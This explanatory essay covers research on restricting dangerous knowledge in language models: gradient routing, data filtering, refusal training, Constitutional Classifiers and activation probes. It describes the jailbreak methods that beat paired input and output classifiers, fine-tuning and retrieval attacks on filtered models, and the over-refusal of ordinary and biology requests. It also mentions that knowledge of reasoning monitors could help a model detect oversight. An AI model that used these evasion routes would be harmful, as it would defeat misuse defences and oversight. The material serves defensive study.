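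Gradient routing is meant to produce all 16 from a single training run. In ordinary training, every example can change every weight. The gradient is the list of changes that would reduce the model's error on an example, and gradient routing applies only some of those changes, depending on the example's subject. GRAM (Gradient-Routed Auxiliary Modules) is a version that the company AE Studio developed with Anthropic. It adds neurons to every layer of a language model and divides them into modules, one for each restricted subject.

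General text trains the model in the usual way. When a text on virology comes up, the model uses its general knowledge together with the virology module to predict the next token, but only the module learns from the result. If θ_v stands for the module's weights, the update is

θ_v ← θ_v − η · ∂L/∂θ_v,

while the general weights stay as they were. L is again the prediction error, and η sets the size of each step. Over many texts, knowledge specific to virology builds up in the module, because nothing else can store it. The developer can later delete the module, or leave it in place for trusted users.

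The researchers began with a small model and a collection of children's stories sorted by topic. With a topic's module deleted, the model performed almost the same as one trained without those stories. They then used a realistic mix of web pages, code and scientific papers, with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and an obscure programming language. Deletion again worked about as well as filtering the training data, and it didn't harm general performance. Restoring the deleted knowledge by training on a small amount of harmful text was about as hard as with a filtered model, but knowledge hidden by an unlearning method came back easily.

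They repeated the experiment at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights. GRAM matched filtering at every size, and the difference between having a module and lacking it grew with model size. This is encouraging, but leading models are much larger than 5 billion weights. The tests also measured how well the models predicted text, not whether they could help someone carry out a task. Anthropic calls the results preliminary, hasn't used GRAM in any Claude model, and isn't sure it ever will.

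GRAM still requires a way to recognise each subject in order to decide which texts train which module. A mislabelled virology paper would train the general weights, and deleting the module wouldn't remove what the model learned from it there. The developer also still has the complete model, which could be stolen, whereas filtering leaves no such copy. A developer releasing an open-weight model would have to delete the module first, because users could otherwise leave it switched on.

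Anthropic also notes that some dangerous capabilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for GRAM, filtering or any other method to separate them. A module can hold the names and properties of particular viruses, but thousands of harmless tasks require the ability to plan an experiment or find an error in a calculation.

### Looking up what the model never learned

A model without dangerous knowledge can still use it if someone provides it. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models did poorly on the questions alone but well when the prompt included the relevant abstract, because they could still read it and reason about it.

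Circuit breaking helped here, since it disrupts the model's processing of dangerous subjects wherever the information comes from. Filtering and circuit breaking together withstood more kinds of attack than either did alone, but no combination withstood an attacker who trained the model further and then supplied the documents. Training models on false biology was also meant to protect them, but it gave no clear benefit over filtering and often raised the filtered models' scores on the exam, perhaps because the invented texts familiarised them with the subject.

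The abstract test made retrieval easy because each prompt contained the exact document needed to answer the question. A person planning an attack would first have to know what to look for. O'Brien and colleagues also observe that anyone who can connect a model to a search engine can use the search engine without the model, so the model may add little. That is true when one paper answers the question, but less so when the work involves finding thirty papers, noticing that two of them contradict each other and deciding which to believe. A capable AI agent, a model that can use tools and work through many steps on its own, could save an attacker much of that effort even if it started with no knowledge of the subject.

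Lookup is easier to control in a hosted model because the provider runs the search tool and can block certain sources or watch for suspicious series of searches. Someone who downloads an open model can connect it to any library they like. Even then, if the training data was filtered, an attacker still has to find the right material, which may be hard when the most dangerous details were never published.

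### Working out what the filter removed

A model that reasons well might also work out some of the removed knowledge for itself, since people originally discovered it by starting from more general knowledge.

How far this undermines removal depends on the kind of knowledge. Reasoning alone can't reveal the year an organisation was founded. Much of biology is similar, because often only an experiment can show which mutation lets a virus do something new. A model could suggest candidates, but someone would have to test them. Removal is less effective in cybersecurity, because a program's flaws follow from its code. A model that understands programming can find them without having read about hacking, and it can usually test its ideas on a computer within seconds. Removing such a model's knowledge of known attacks would leave most of the danger.

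The experiments provide little evidence about how much of the removed knowledge strong models could reconstruct. The models in *Deep Ignorance* were small, and their developers stopped training them once the unfiltered version reached about 50 per cent on the biology questions. Such models can't work out much by reasoning. Models that reason better depend less on having memorised particular facts, so the benefit of filtering out facts could shrink as models improve.

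Anthropic considered these limits and decided against using data filtering to address chemical and biological weapons risks in its own models. Jerry Wei, who works on misuse safeguards there, explained the decision on X. Removing only very specific information had a fairly small effect on the models' capabilities. Broader filtering gave mixed results, and going further would probably have removed so much biology and chemistry that the models became much less useful to scientists. Wei expected the problem to grow as models do more of their own research with tools. Anthropic had also tried filtering that kind of data and found it gave too little assurance. The company chose to rely on classifiers instead.

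Wei gave no figures, and didn't describe the filters or the size of the models, so outsiders can't tell how hard the company tried. The decision also concerns hosted models, where Anthropic can screen every request and answer. The makers of an open-weight model can't do that, so a filter that adds weeks to an attacker's work may be worth having even if it wouldn't stop a capable model with a search engine.

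## Whether a model can refuse what it does not understand

A model that never learned virology will still get questions about viruses. Filtering its training data doesn't teach it how to handle them, and it may well make up an answer. Its developer would usually prefer a refusal, because a confident wrong answer can hurt someone and because a user can paste in the papers that the filter removed.

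If refusals depend on the capability they restrict, a model without that capability should be bad at refusing. Several groups have tested this by filtering the training data of small models and checking whether the models could still recognise harm, avoid it or decline to help with it. Their results for abusive language look quite different from those for technical knowledge.

### Teaching a model about racism

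Jeff Wu's *Filtering vs finetuning* (2021), a blog post on how to stop language models from writing racist text, argues against filtering. Suppose a developer removes every racist document from the training data, and a user then asks for an essay defending a racist claim. The model has read many other essays and claims, so it may write this essay quite well without ever having seen any racist text. Wu preferred to leave the racist documents in, so that the model learns about racism in pretraining, and then fine-tune it to argue against the claim. Wu compared this to raising an anti-racist child by teaching them about racism and how to combat it rather than sheltering them from it, but called the analogy very imperfect.

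Wu conceded that fine-tuning takes more work. Someone has to write good examples and decide how the model should behave, whereas someone building a filter can just be cautious. But filtering only postpones that decision, because users will still ask for a racist essay. Wu predicted that filtering would work less well as models improve, because a better model can infer what such an essay needs. Fine-tuning would work better, because a better model needs fewer examples to learn the values behind them. Wu had no strong opinion on what developers should do in 2021.

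This argument works well for racist essays. Writing them requires only general writing skill, as did GPT-4V's songs in praise of hate groups, so a filter could weaken the model's ability to recognise the harm more than its ability to cause it.

### Filtering out toxic text

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) measured how removing toxic text from training data affects a model's tendency to produce such text and its ability to recognise it. They trained models of 1.5 billion weights on web text, after scoring each document with the Perspective API, a classifier that estimates how likely a text is to be insulting, obscene or threatening. Their strictest filter removed every document that scored above 0.3 out of 1, which left 61 per cent of the data. The resulting model's scores for producing toxic text fell by an average of 52 per cent across three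 measures. Its accuracy at spotting toxic text fell by an average of 5 per cent across four tests, even though they had fine-tuned every model for that task.

Accuracy fell only slightly on the Toxigen test, from 91.1 to 90.2 per cent, but much more on the last round of DynaHate, a collection of examples written to fool detectors, where it fell from 84.2 to 75.6 per cent.

A shortage of text probably doesn't explain this. When Longpre and colleagues filtered the same collection for quality instead, they removed more than half of it, and detection improved. The best detector came from an inverse filter, which removed the least toxic 8 per cent of the data, though this model also produced more toxic text. Exposure therefore helps a model recognise abuse, especially when it is disguised. But the heavily filtered model still spotted most of the abuse after some training, so the dependence is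 weak.

A model that can spot abuse may still produce it. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues at Harvard (2025) tested whether exposure to abusive text also makes a model easier to correct. They trained models with a billion weights on a fixed amount of clean web text, plus varying amounts of posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The posts made up between 0 and 25 per cent of each model's training data.

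They expected the posts to help because a model has more concepts to represent than its activations have dimensions, so concepts have to share directions. If v_i is the direction for concept i, with length 1, then its entanglement is

E_i = the largest value of |v_i · v_j| over all other concepts j.

A concept's entanglement is 0 if its direction is at right angles to all the others and 1 if it lies along the same line as another. Pushing a model away from an entangled concept also pushes it along other concepts and damages unrelated abilities. In a toy network with 12 concepts and 4 dimensions, concepts that were rare in the training data were the most entangled, and they became less entangled as Li and colleagues added examples.

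They then tried several ways of making the larger models less toxic. One was steering, which finds the direction for toxicity in 30 small components of the network and shifts the activations away from it as the model generates text. The table compares the model trained on clean text with the one whose training data was 10 per cent 4chan posts. Toxicity is scored from 0 to 100, and prediction error measures damage to general ability.

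| Correction | Toxicity, clean data | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Prediction error, clean data | Prediction error, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| A prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| Training on pairs of better and worse answers | 38.9 | 27.5 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

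Without correction, the model trained on 4chan posts was more toxic than the clean model, but every correction worked better on it. Steering became less effective when 4chan posts made up more than 10 per cent of the training data, though it still worked better than on the clean model.

These figures make the 4chan model look somewhat better than it should, because steering damaged it more than the clean model. It is fairer to compare medium steering on the 4chan model with strong steering on the clean one, since these did about equal damage. In that comparison, the 4chan model was far less toxic on the prompts in the table (8.2 against 19.8), but slightly more toxic on a second set of prompts (14.3 against 13.3). Li and colleagues also attacked both models with 200 harmful prompts written to defeat safeguards. Under strong steering, 46 per cent succeeded against the clean model and 38.5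 per cent against the 4chan model, a difference of 15 prompts that could be due to chance.

### When safe data weakens refusals

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) studied refusals directly. They scored web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful) and trained models of 1.7 billion weights on different selections of those pages. They then trained each model to refuse harmful requests, and finally trained it on school mathematics problems. These problems are harmless, but training on them tends to weaken refusals. The table shows how often harmful requests succeeded after this last step.

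| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| All pages | 38.8% |
| Only pages that scored 0 | 43.8% |
| The same, plus rewritten versions of pages that scored 1 to 3 | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals based on pages that scored 4 or 5 | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral lessons drawn from those refusals | 20.0% |

The model trained only on safe pages complied with harmful requests most often. Maini and colleagues conclude that it never learned how to respond to harmful patterns because it never saw any. But it differed from the unfiltered model by only five points, and that difference measures whether refusals survived later training, not whether the model could learn them. Before training on the mathematics problems, the main models in the study refused nearly every harmful request.

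Most of the improvement came from text that Maini and colleagues used other language models to write. For example, they turned a page that was little more than a caption for a postcard of a lynching into a conversation in which a parent explains lynching to a child. This fits Wu's advice to teach a model about racism better than it fits Wu's willingness to leave the original documents in.

Another safeguard relied explicitly on the model's ability to recognise harmful text. Maini and colleagues scattered a warning marker through harmful pages during pretraining, so the model had to read harmful text to learn what the marker meant. When the trained model wrote an answer, a program compared several possible continuations at each step and dropped the half most likely to be followed by the marker. Together with the rewritten data, this reduced the share of attacks that succeeded to 8.4 per cent,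 compared with about 30 per cent when the marker was used only in fine-tuning.

### Removing medicine word by word

A model can be abusive without specialist knowledge, so these experiments don't show what happens when a filter removes that knowledge. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, by Neil Rathi and Alec Radford, is the closest test. They couldn't afford to train models large enough to be dangerous, so they used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. They tried to make models bad at medicine, including virology, while keeping them good at the rest of biology.

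Filters usually drop whole documents. But only about 23 per cent of the documents in this training collection contained no medical words, so a document filter must either keep a lot of medical text or remove a lot of other text. Rathi and Radford's document filter did both. It flagged 18 per cent of documents, and only about half of the tokens in those were medical.

To filter single tokens, Rathi and Radford first had to label them. They used an existing model, Google's Gemma 2 9B, and a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into thousands of features, many of which respond to one kind of content. Another language model described the features and picked out those about medicine, of which about 600 passed a check on the descriptions. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features. It also counted if it activated one and stood next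 to a medical token, so that the filter would catch all of "insert the catheter" and not just the last word. Rathi and Radford then used these labels to train a small classifier that needed little compute and could process the whole collection. As with other filters, the medical knowledge came from outside the model they were protecting.

They removed the medical tokens in two ways. In masking, the model still reads them but learns nothing from trying to predict them. Its training loss becomes

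L = −Σ m_t · log p(x_t | all earlier tokens),

where x_t is the token at position t and m_t is 0 for medical tokens and 1 for the rest. In removal, they also replaced each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never read it at all.

To measure the effect, they worked out how much computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as badly as the filtered one. If C_filtered is the computation spent on the filtered model and C_equal is that smaller amount, the slowdown is

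C_filtered / C_equal.

For the largest models, with 1.8 billion weights, token removal gave a slowdown of more than 7,000 times, and document filtering gave one of about 30 times. Both figures grew with model size. The 7,000 figure is probably an extrapolation. By a rough calculation, the smallest model in the series, with 61 million weights, used about 1/900 of the largest one's computation, so the researchers would have had to extend their trend line below the smallest model.

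The filtered models also scored close to chance on two medical licensing and entrance exams. Their scores fell slightly in biology and not noticeably in most other subjects. One model answered that adults usually get botulism, a form of food poisoning, from bullying, peer pressure and social media. The medical knowledge was also hard to restore. An attacker with the weights needed 13 times as much medical text to restore it after token removal as after RMU.

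### Teaching the filtered models to refuse

Rathi and Radford then trained the largest models to refuse medical questions. They fine-tuned each one on commonly searched health questions, answered with a one-sentence refusal, and on everyday requests, answered normally. They tested the models on new questions of both kinds and repeated the whole procedure three times.

The model trained with token removal refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, and it was no more likely to refuse everyday requests. The model trained with masking refused medical questions slightly less often than the unfiltered model. The document-filtered model generalised badly, refusing everyday requests almost as often as medical ones. It did better when the researchers trained the models to produce a single refusal marker instead of a sentence, so the form of the refusal may have caused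 part of its trouble, but it still did much worse than the token-removal model.

A model trained on almost no medical text therefore learned to refuse medical questions better than one trained on a great deal of it. This is direct evidence against the idea that a model must understand a subject to refuse to discuss it.

The advantage may not carry over to commercial chatbots. If token removal doubled the refusal rate, the unfiltered model refused at most half of the medical questions it should have. Developers can do much better than that with ordinary refusal training, as OpenAI did when it taught GPT-4V not to identify people. With more training, the unfiltered model might have refused as often as the filtered one. The result is good evidence that ignorance doesn't prevent a model from refusing, but weaker evidence that it helps.

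### Familiar and unfamiliar text

Rathi and Radford suggest that the model learned to separate the kinds of text it had trained on from the kinds it hadn't. A model that has never seen the word "thrombus" can treat it as a reason to refuse without knowing what it means. Toxic text gives no such signal, because it consists largely of ordinary words that the model has seen in harmless sentences. This would explain why filtering makes toxicity harder to recognise but not medicine.

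They tested the idea with linear probes. A probe on a filtered model could separate medical from non-medical tokens almost as well as a probe on an unfiltered one, and the gap shrank as the models grew. But token-filtered models did much worse than unfiltered ones at telling papers on neurology from papers on infectious disease, because both subjects are unfamiliar to a model trained on neither.

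The difference between masking and removal fits this account too. A masked model has read the medical words, so they are less unfamiliar to it. The document-filtered model is harder to explain. It had seen some medical text in documents that the filter missed, so medicine would have been only partly unfamiliar. But medicine was entirely familiar to the unfiltered model, which did not refuse everyday requests. Perhaps the document-filtered model knew too little medicine to recognise the subject by its content, but enough that it could not recognise the subject by its unfamiliarity.

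A model that refuses questions because they are unfamiliar has to refuse the whole subject, since it can't distinguish a dangerous question about viruses from a student's. That would make an ordinary chatbot much less useful. Much less is lost here, because the developer has already given up the harmless uses by filtering, and the model could only have answered the student with nonsense.

The model might also refuse questions about a harmless subject, such as a rare language or a new sport, because the training data happened to lack it and it was therefore unfamiliar. The experiment can't rule this out, because the everyday requests were on familiar subjects. A better test would be to filter out two subjects, train the model to refuse one, and check whether it also refuses the other. Rathi and Radford conclude from the neurology result that filtering doesn't allow fine control over several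 removed subjects.

The refusals would probably not survive tampering either. Training the model on medical papers would restore the knowledge and make the words familiar, so both protections would weaken together. The refusals might hold up better against a user who pastes a medical paper into the prompt, since the paper would be full of unfamiliar words, but the test questions were ordinary health searches and didn't cover that case.

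### Medicine as a stand-in for weapons

Medicine is a large subject with its own vocabulary, and most everyday requests have nothing to do with it. The knowledge that worries developers, by contrast, is a small part of biology and shares most of its terms with harmless research. If a developer filtered out only the dangerous part, words such as "capsid" would stay familiar, and the signal that seems to have driven these refusals would be weaker. A wider filter would restore the signal, but it would have the drawback that Anthropic was unwilling to accept when it decided against filtering biology and chemistry out of its own models.

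The effect of scale is also uncertain. Leading models have far more than 1.8 billion weights, and the neurology test used only the smallest models, with 61 million. The filtered models' weakness in telling medical subfields apart might shrink with size, as their smaller weakness in recognising medicine did. It might also persist, because the filtered text contains very little neurology regardless of the size of the model trained on it.

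Wu's forecast that filtering would work less well as models improved did not hold in these experiments, where the slowdown grew with every increase in model size. But Wu was writing about racism, which a model can reconstruct from general knowledge much more easily than the treatment of a blood clot. Rathi and Radford also allow that the trend could reverse. A sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few passages a filter misses, or from a handful of documents it finds with a search tool. They think filtering would still help even then, because the model would have to reason at length about the unfamiliar subject, which would give a classifier more text in which to spot the danger.

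### Propensities and knowledge

O'Brien and colleagues noticed that their success with filtering seemed to contradict Maini's and Li's results. When they attacked some of Maini's models, the filtered versions did not consistently resist fine-tuning attacks better than the unfiltered ones, and prompts that began with a series of examples of bad behaviour also worked against them.

To reconcile the findings, O'Brien and colleagues speculated that filtering works on knowledge but not on propensities. In their account, scientific and engineering facts are precise and come from a small share of the training documents, so a model trained without those documents lacks the facts. Being abusive or trying to comply with a harmful request takes no precise knowledge, and a model can pick up such a tendency from almost any text. It may also need examples of bad behaviour in its training data to learn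 to avoid it.

The proposal fits most of the evidence. Filtering made models worse at recognising toxicity and harder to correct, while it made them ignorant of medicine and of dangerous biology. But refusing to discuss medicine is also a propensity, and the proposal doesn't cover what happens to that propensity when the knowledge is gone. The *Deep Ignorance* models couldn't settle this because O'Brien and colleagues did not train them to follow instructions. Rathi and Radford's results suggest that a model needs some way to recognise a subject in order to refuse it, and that unfamiliarity can be enough when the filter is thorough and the subject has its own vocabulary.

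Toxicity doesn't fit the proposal perfectly either. In Longpre and colleagues' experiment, filtering halved toxic output, so it clearly affected a propensity, but it also damaged the model's ability to recognise toxicity. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the model trained on clean data was likewise less toxic until someone tried to correct it. Filtering can therefore improve a model's initial behaviour and still make later safety training less effective. A developer who plans no further training might reasonably filter out toxic text, while one who plans a lot might do better to keep some of it.

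### Filtering out stories about misbehaving AI

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) tested a different kind of propensity. Web text contains many stories and research papers about AI systems that deceive people or resist being switched off, and a model trained on them might learn that systems like itself behave this way. Kyle O'Brien, who co-led *Deep Ignorance*, also worked on this study.

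Tice and colleagues trained models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch. One filter removed general discussion of AI and mentions of villainous machines such as HAL 9000, and flagged about 9 per cent of the main training data. The group trained two other models on the unfiltered data plus millions of invented documents, which made up about 1 per cent of their training data. These documents showed AI systems behaving well in high-stakes situations for one model and badly for the other. The group then gave each model thousands of scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, meaning contrary to what its developers intend. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action before any safety training.

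| Training data | Scenarios like those in the invented documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Unfiltered, plus documents about bad behaviour | 51% | 40% |
| Unfiltered, plus documents about good behaviour | 9% | 6% |

Filtering improved the model's choices without any exposure to bad behaviour, which a strict reading of O'Brien and colleagues' proposal would not predict. But adding good examples worked much better, and also filtering the data made little further difference. In many of these examples, an AI system considers a harmful action and decides against it, so the model learns about the misbehaviour and the right response together. This is close to what Wu recommended for racism, except that it happens during pretraining.

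A model that chose at random would pick the misaligned action half the time. The unfiltered model picked it slightly less often than that, so it had no strong leaning towards misbehaviour. Training on the documents about bad behaviour raised that rate only to about half, and only on the scenarios the documents resembled. Tice and colleagues also note that choosing between two written options is much simpler than a real task, and that they lacked the resources to repeat the training runs and measure how much the results vary between runs.

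All the models then went through the same safety training. Afterwards, the one trained on extra stories of bad behaviour chose misaligned actions less often than the unfiltered model, as Li and colleagues' work on 4chan posts would suggest. Tice and colleagues think the stories may have made the behaviour easier for later training to target. But when they added such documents only towards the end of pretraining, the harm could persist after safety training. The model trained on good examples did best throughout. With a prompt telling it to be helpful, honest and harmless, it chose the misaligned action 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the unfiltered model.

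Tice and colleagues would still filter some text about AI, such as detailed accounts of how developers monitor a model's written reasoning, which could help the model work out when somebody is watching. Filters have been most successful at removing this kind of precise knowledge, which comes from a small number of documents. For other text about AI, Tice and colleagues suggest that developers might add good examples and rewrite some of the bad ones with more context.

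## Classifiers that screen requests and answers

Anthropic's chatbot keeps its knowledge of viruses, and separate classifiers screen users' requests and the chatbot's answers. These classifiers have to recognise dangerous biology but not write protocols or explain why an experiment failed, so they can run in a program that users can't question. When someone finds a way around the classifiers, Anthropic can retrain them without changing the chatbot.

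### How Anthropic builds a classifier from written rules

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) set out in *Constitutional Classifiers* to stop universal jailbreaks, ways of prompting that get past a model's safeguards on nearly every question in a subject. An amateur trying to make a weapon would need correct, detailed answers to many questions in a row, so a jailbreak that works only once would be much less useful to them than a universal one.

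People first write a constitution, a list in ordinary language of what to block and what to allow. The constitution for chemical weapons prohibits help with acquiring, producing or dispersing the most tightly controlled chemicals, as listed in an international treaty. It allows school chemistry, household cleaning products and the chemistry of cooking. The classifier is meant to ignore harmful requests unrelated to chemistry, such as planning a phishing scam, because other safeguards handle those.

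A language model then turns the rules into examples. Anthropic uses a "helpful-only" model, which has no training in refusal. This model writes questions in every category of the constitution, followed by harmful and harmless answers. Another model removes any refusals. Software multiplies the examples by translating them, rewording them and inserting them into known jailbreaks, so that the classifier learns to judge content regardless of wording. Contractors supply more harmless text.

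Finally, Anthropic fine-tunes two language models on these examples. The input classifier reads the user's request. The output classifier reads the answer while the chatbot is writing it, and after every token it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. Its training loss is

L = λ · L_next + Σ_k BCE(y, p_k),

where y is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one, and p_k is the estimate after k tokens. BCE, binary cross-entropy, is a penalty that grows as the estimate moves away from the truth. L_next is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token, which helps the classifier keep its command of language, and λ sets its weight. As training goes on, the highest estimate so far gradually replaces p_k, because a running system can't take back a decision to stop.

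If an estimate passes the threshold, the system cuts off the answer, but the user may already have read something useful. In a test with 10,000 jailbreak attempts, 1.17 per cent of the answers had revealed harmful information before the output classifier stopped them.

### Robustness, false refusals and cost

Anthropic tested a prototype by inviting 405 people to break it and offering up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 of them took an active part, spending an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours. No submitted jailbreak produced answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model gave. The most successful participant got fully detailed answers to six questions across all their attempts.

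The prototype also refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic to Claude. A system that refuses so many requests should be hard to break, so the contest is weaker evidence than its length suggests.

Sharma and colleagues then replayed a sample of the contest's prompts against different combinations of safeguards. About 16 per cent succeeded against a model with no safety training, 14 per cent against one with refusal training, 2 per cent once they added an input classifier, and 0.5 per cent with both classifiers. The first figure is low because many participants had watered down their questions to get past the prototype. Even so, refusal training by itself reduced the success rate only slightly.

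A second system used smaller classifiers, a longer list of harmless topics and a constitution that covered only chemical weapons. It blocked more than 95 per cent of automatically generated jailbreaks, compared with 14 per cent for refusal training alone. It raised the share of refused conversations by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals in a sample of 5,000, and added 23.7 per cent to the cost of running the chatbot. The contest's participants never attacked this version, and an inventive person might do better than the automated attacks.

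Partial blocking can matter a great deal if a weapon takes many steps. Suppose it takes 50, all of which must succeed, and an attacker manages 95 per cent of steps with a full answer and 50 per cent with a half-detailed one. If the classifiers let through full answers for 60 per cent of steps and half-detailed ones for the rest, the chance of success at each step is

0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77.

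The chance of completing all 50 then falls from 0.95⁵⁰, about 8 per cent, to 0.77⁵⁰, about two in a million. Sharma and colleagues offer this model only as an illustration. It assumes that the steps are independent and that an attacker cannot notice a failure and ask again.

### What a biology classifier has to know

The easiest decision for a classifier is whether a request concerns biology. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) notes that OpenAI's safeguards begin with a fast classifier that makes only this decision and passes biological content on for closer inspection.

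Separating textbook virology from help with a weapon is much harder. Virology textbooks explain how viruses enter cells. A question about making a virus enter a different kind of cell might come from a gene-therapy laboratory, which uses modified viruses to deliver genes, or from someone who wants to make a disease spread to new hosts.

The best measurements of how much knowledge this takes come from chemistry. Sharma and colleagues' second system flagged 1.5 per cent of the chemistry questions in MMLU, the exam in 57 subjects, and 26 per cent of those in GPQA, an exam written for people with graduate training, though all the questions were harmless. The classifier seems to have flagged difficult questions because it couldn't interpret them. Larger classifiers generally raised fewer false alarms on both exams, which supports the premise that sorting requests within a subject takes knowledge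 of the subject. However, the comparison held robustness at only 20 per cent, so the trend may not appear at the level a working system needs.

Most of what a biology classifier appears to know is somebody else's judgement, passed down to it:

| Decision | What it takes | Where the judgement comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Is this about biology? | Vocabulary | A small topic classifier |
| Which topics are off limits? | A view of which risks are acceptable | The people who write the constitution |
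| Does this request fall under one of them? | Enough biology to see what an answer is for | Examples written by a capable model that doesn't refuse |
| How sure must the classifier be? | A view of how bad each kind of mistake is | The developer, who sets thresholds using harmless traffic |
| May this person have the answer? | Evidence about the person | Staff who check applications |

The work in the third row requires the restricted capability. A model must be able to write convincing harmful answers to produce good training examples, and if its examples misrepresent what makes a step dangerous, the classifier will learn the same mistake. But as with data filters, the company needs that model only while building the classifier.

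A classifier can also inherit unintended judgements from the model it is built on. Sharma and colleagues got better results when they started from a base model than from one with safety training. They suspect that safety training had given the model a broader definition of harm, such as treating all talk of explosives as dangerous, which interfered with the narrower rule they wanted. Including examples written from the constitution's list of harmless content improved robustness by more than 40 per cent, because a classifier that can better identify what to allow can use a stricter threshold.

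Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, shows how much depends on the second row. At launch, the company blocked it from answering almost all biology questions and sent them to an older, less capable model instead. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), safeguards on all subjects together triggered in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average. In August, the company rewrote the rules that separate allowed from restricted biology. Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the number of biology questions sent to the older model then fell by about 85 per cent. Much of the earlier over-blocking therefore resulted from the rules people had written, not from the classifier's inability to apply them.

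The new rules still block dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology, some of which is medically valuable. Constantin points out that developing a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against, and that the blood-pressure drug captopril came from toxins in snake venom. For these fields, Anthropic has fallen back on something close to domain recognition, applied to a smaller domain.

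Researchers can get past the block by proving who they are. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, and that organisations doing beneficial biomedical or security work can apply for Mythos, which has looser safeguards. According to an Anthropic report on its safeguards, staff vet such users by hand, checking whether the organisation is legitimate, whether it complies with company policy and how well it protects its information. Anthropic can sell one model in two forms because most of the screening happens outside the model.

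### Reading the answer together with the question

By 2026, attackers had found two weaknesses in Anthropic's pair of classifiers, one of which screened only requests and the other only answers. They could scatter a harmful request through a long harmless text, and the input classifier failed to piece it together. They could also have the chatbot write an answer that looked innocent when read without the request.

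Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair with a single exchange classifier, which reads the answer alongside the question. It was harder to fool but took 50% more compute to run. To reduce this, they had a small classifier screen all traffic and pass about a tenth of it to a larger one. The small classifier can raise many false alarms without annoying users because it only refers conversations and never refuses them. In the final version, a probe on the guarded model's activations does the first screening.

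In each test, attackers tried to get answers to eight questions about weapons. A serious break is a jailbreak that got answers to more than five of them with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Computing cost (older pair = 100) | Serious breaks per million attempts | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
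| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The last system certainly uses much less compute than the first, but the evidence that it is more robust rests on very few breaks. Attackers found 13 serious breaks in the first system and one in the last, which they tried to break about 198,000 times. At the first system's rate, that many attempts would produce between three and four breaks on average, and would produce one or none by chance about one time in nine. Cunningham and colleagues also compare the final refusal rate of 0.05 per cent with the 0.38 per cent in the 2025 paper. Their own rerun of the older design had a refusal rate of only 0.073 per cent, so most of that improvement seems to have come before the changes in the table.

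No participant found a universal jailbreak for the third or fourth system, but experts working outside the contest found some for the third, with considerable effort and automated tools. A skilled and well-equipped group could therefore probably do more than the paid contests showed.

An attacker who has to disguise everything to get past the classifiers gets much worse scientific help from the model. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two such jailbreaks to Claude Opus 4, its score on graduate-level science questions fell from 74 per cent to 49 per cent with one and 32 per cent with the other. But the gap between the two figures suggests that someone could find a disguise that lowers the score less.

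### Probes that borrow the model's understanding

An outside classifier has to work out for itself what a conversation means. A probe reads the activations of the model that is already working it out. Anthropic's probe computes, at each token t,

p_t = σ(w · a_t + b),

where a_t is the list of activations from every layer of the network, w is a list of learned coefficients, b is a constant, and σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

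Two adjustments to the training made a large difference. The first averages the scores over 16 neighbouring tokens, so that a single odd word can't trigger an alarm. The second deals with harmful answers that begin innocently. Ordinary training would penalise the probe for scoring the opening as harmless, because the whole answer is labelled harmful. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight each token's penalty in proportion to exp(z_t), where z_t is the averaged score before it is converted into a probability. This weighting makes the penalty small for tokens scored as harmless and large for confident false alarms.

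The probe takes very little computation to run. For an open model with 27 billion weights, it uses an estimated 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with roughly 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion weights. On about 7,000 recorded conversations from earlier attacks, a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 beat the smallest separate classifier and nearly matched one built from Claude Haiku 4.5, but it flagged more harmless scientific questions.

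The probe and the outside classifier also tended to misjudge different conversations, more so than two outside classifiers did, so combining them worked better than using either alone. In the final system, the probe passes about 5.5 per cent of traffic to the classifier, and the decision on those conversations weights the probe at 55 per cent and the classifier at 45 per cent.

A probe can only detect distinctions that the model already represents, so the model's capability helps the defence. In the medical experiments, probes on models trained without medicine had trouble telling neurology from infectious disease. A developer who removes biology from a model also removes much of what a biology probe would read. Probes may also catch disguised requests that a strong model can understand but a weaker classifier cannot. The model must decode such a request before it can answer, and the decoded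 meaning may show up in its activations.

The model's knowledge of biology helps it understand a request, but people still supply the rule for whether to allow it. The labels for Anthropic's probe came from a classifier built from Claude Sonnet 4, which had learned to assign them from examples based on the constitution.

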